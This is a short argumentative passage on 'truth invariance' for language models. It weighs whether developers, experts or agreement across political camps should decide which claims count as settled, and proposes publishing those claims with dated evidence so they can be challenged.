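Truth invariance requires someone to choose the claims on which every user gets the same answer. Results from reward models trained on truth suggest that a developer acting alone could introduce a slant without noticing it. If experts choose instead, the dispute becomes whether people trust them. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70 per cent of Republicans thought fact-checkers would favor one side. But if a claim counts as settled only when every camp accepts it, any one camp can prevent a true claim from being settled.

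Agreement between camps is still useful for finding claims that hardly anyone disputes and explanations that both sides will accept. It is a poor way to decide whether vaccines cause autism, because studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children provide much better evidence than ratings. Where direct evidence is strong, the developer should follow it even if one camp objects, and use ratings to choose how to explain it. Where the evidence is weak and informed people disagree, the model should give every user the same account of the disagreement.

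Giving everyone the same answer also means that a wrong decision affects everyone. A developer should therefore publish the claims it treats as settled, with the evidence for each, and let outsiders challenge them. Prelec and colleagues recommend asking about uncertain matters "given current evidence". Recording the date and evidence for each decision would apply the same idea to settled claims and make them easier to reopen when the evidence changes.
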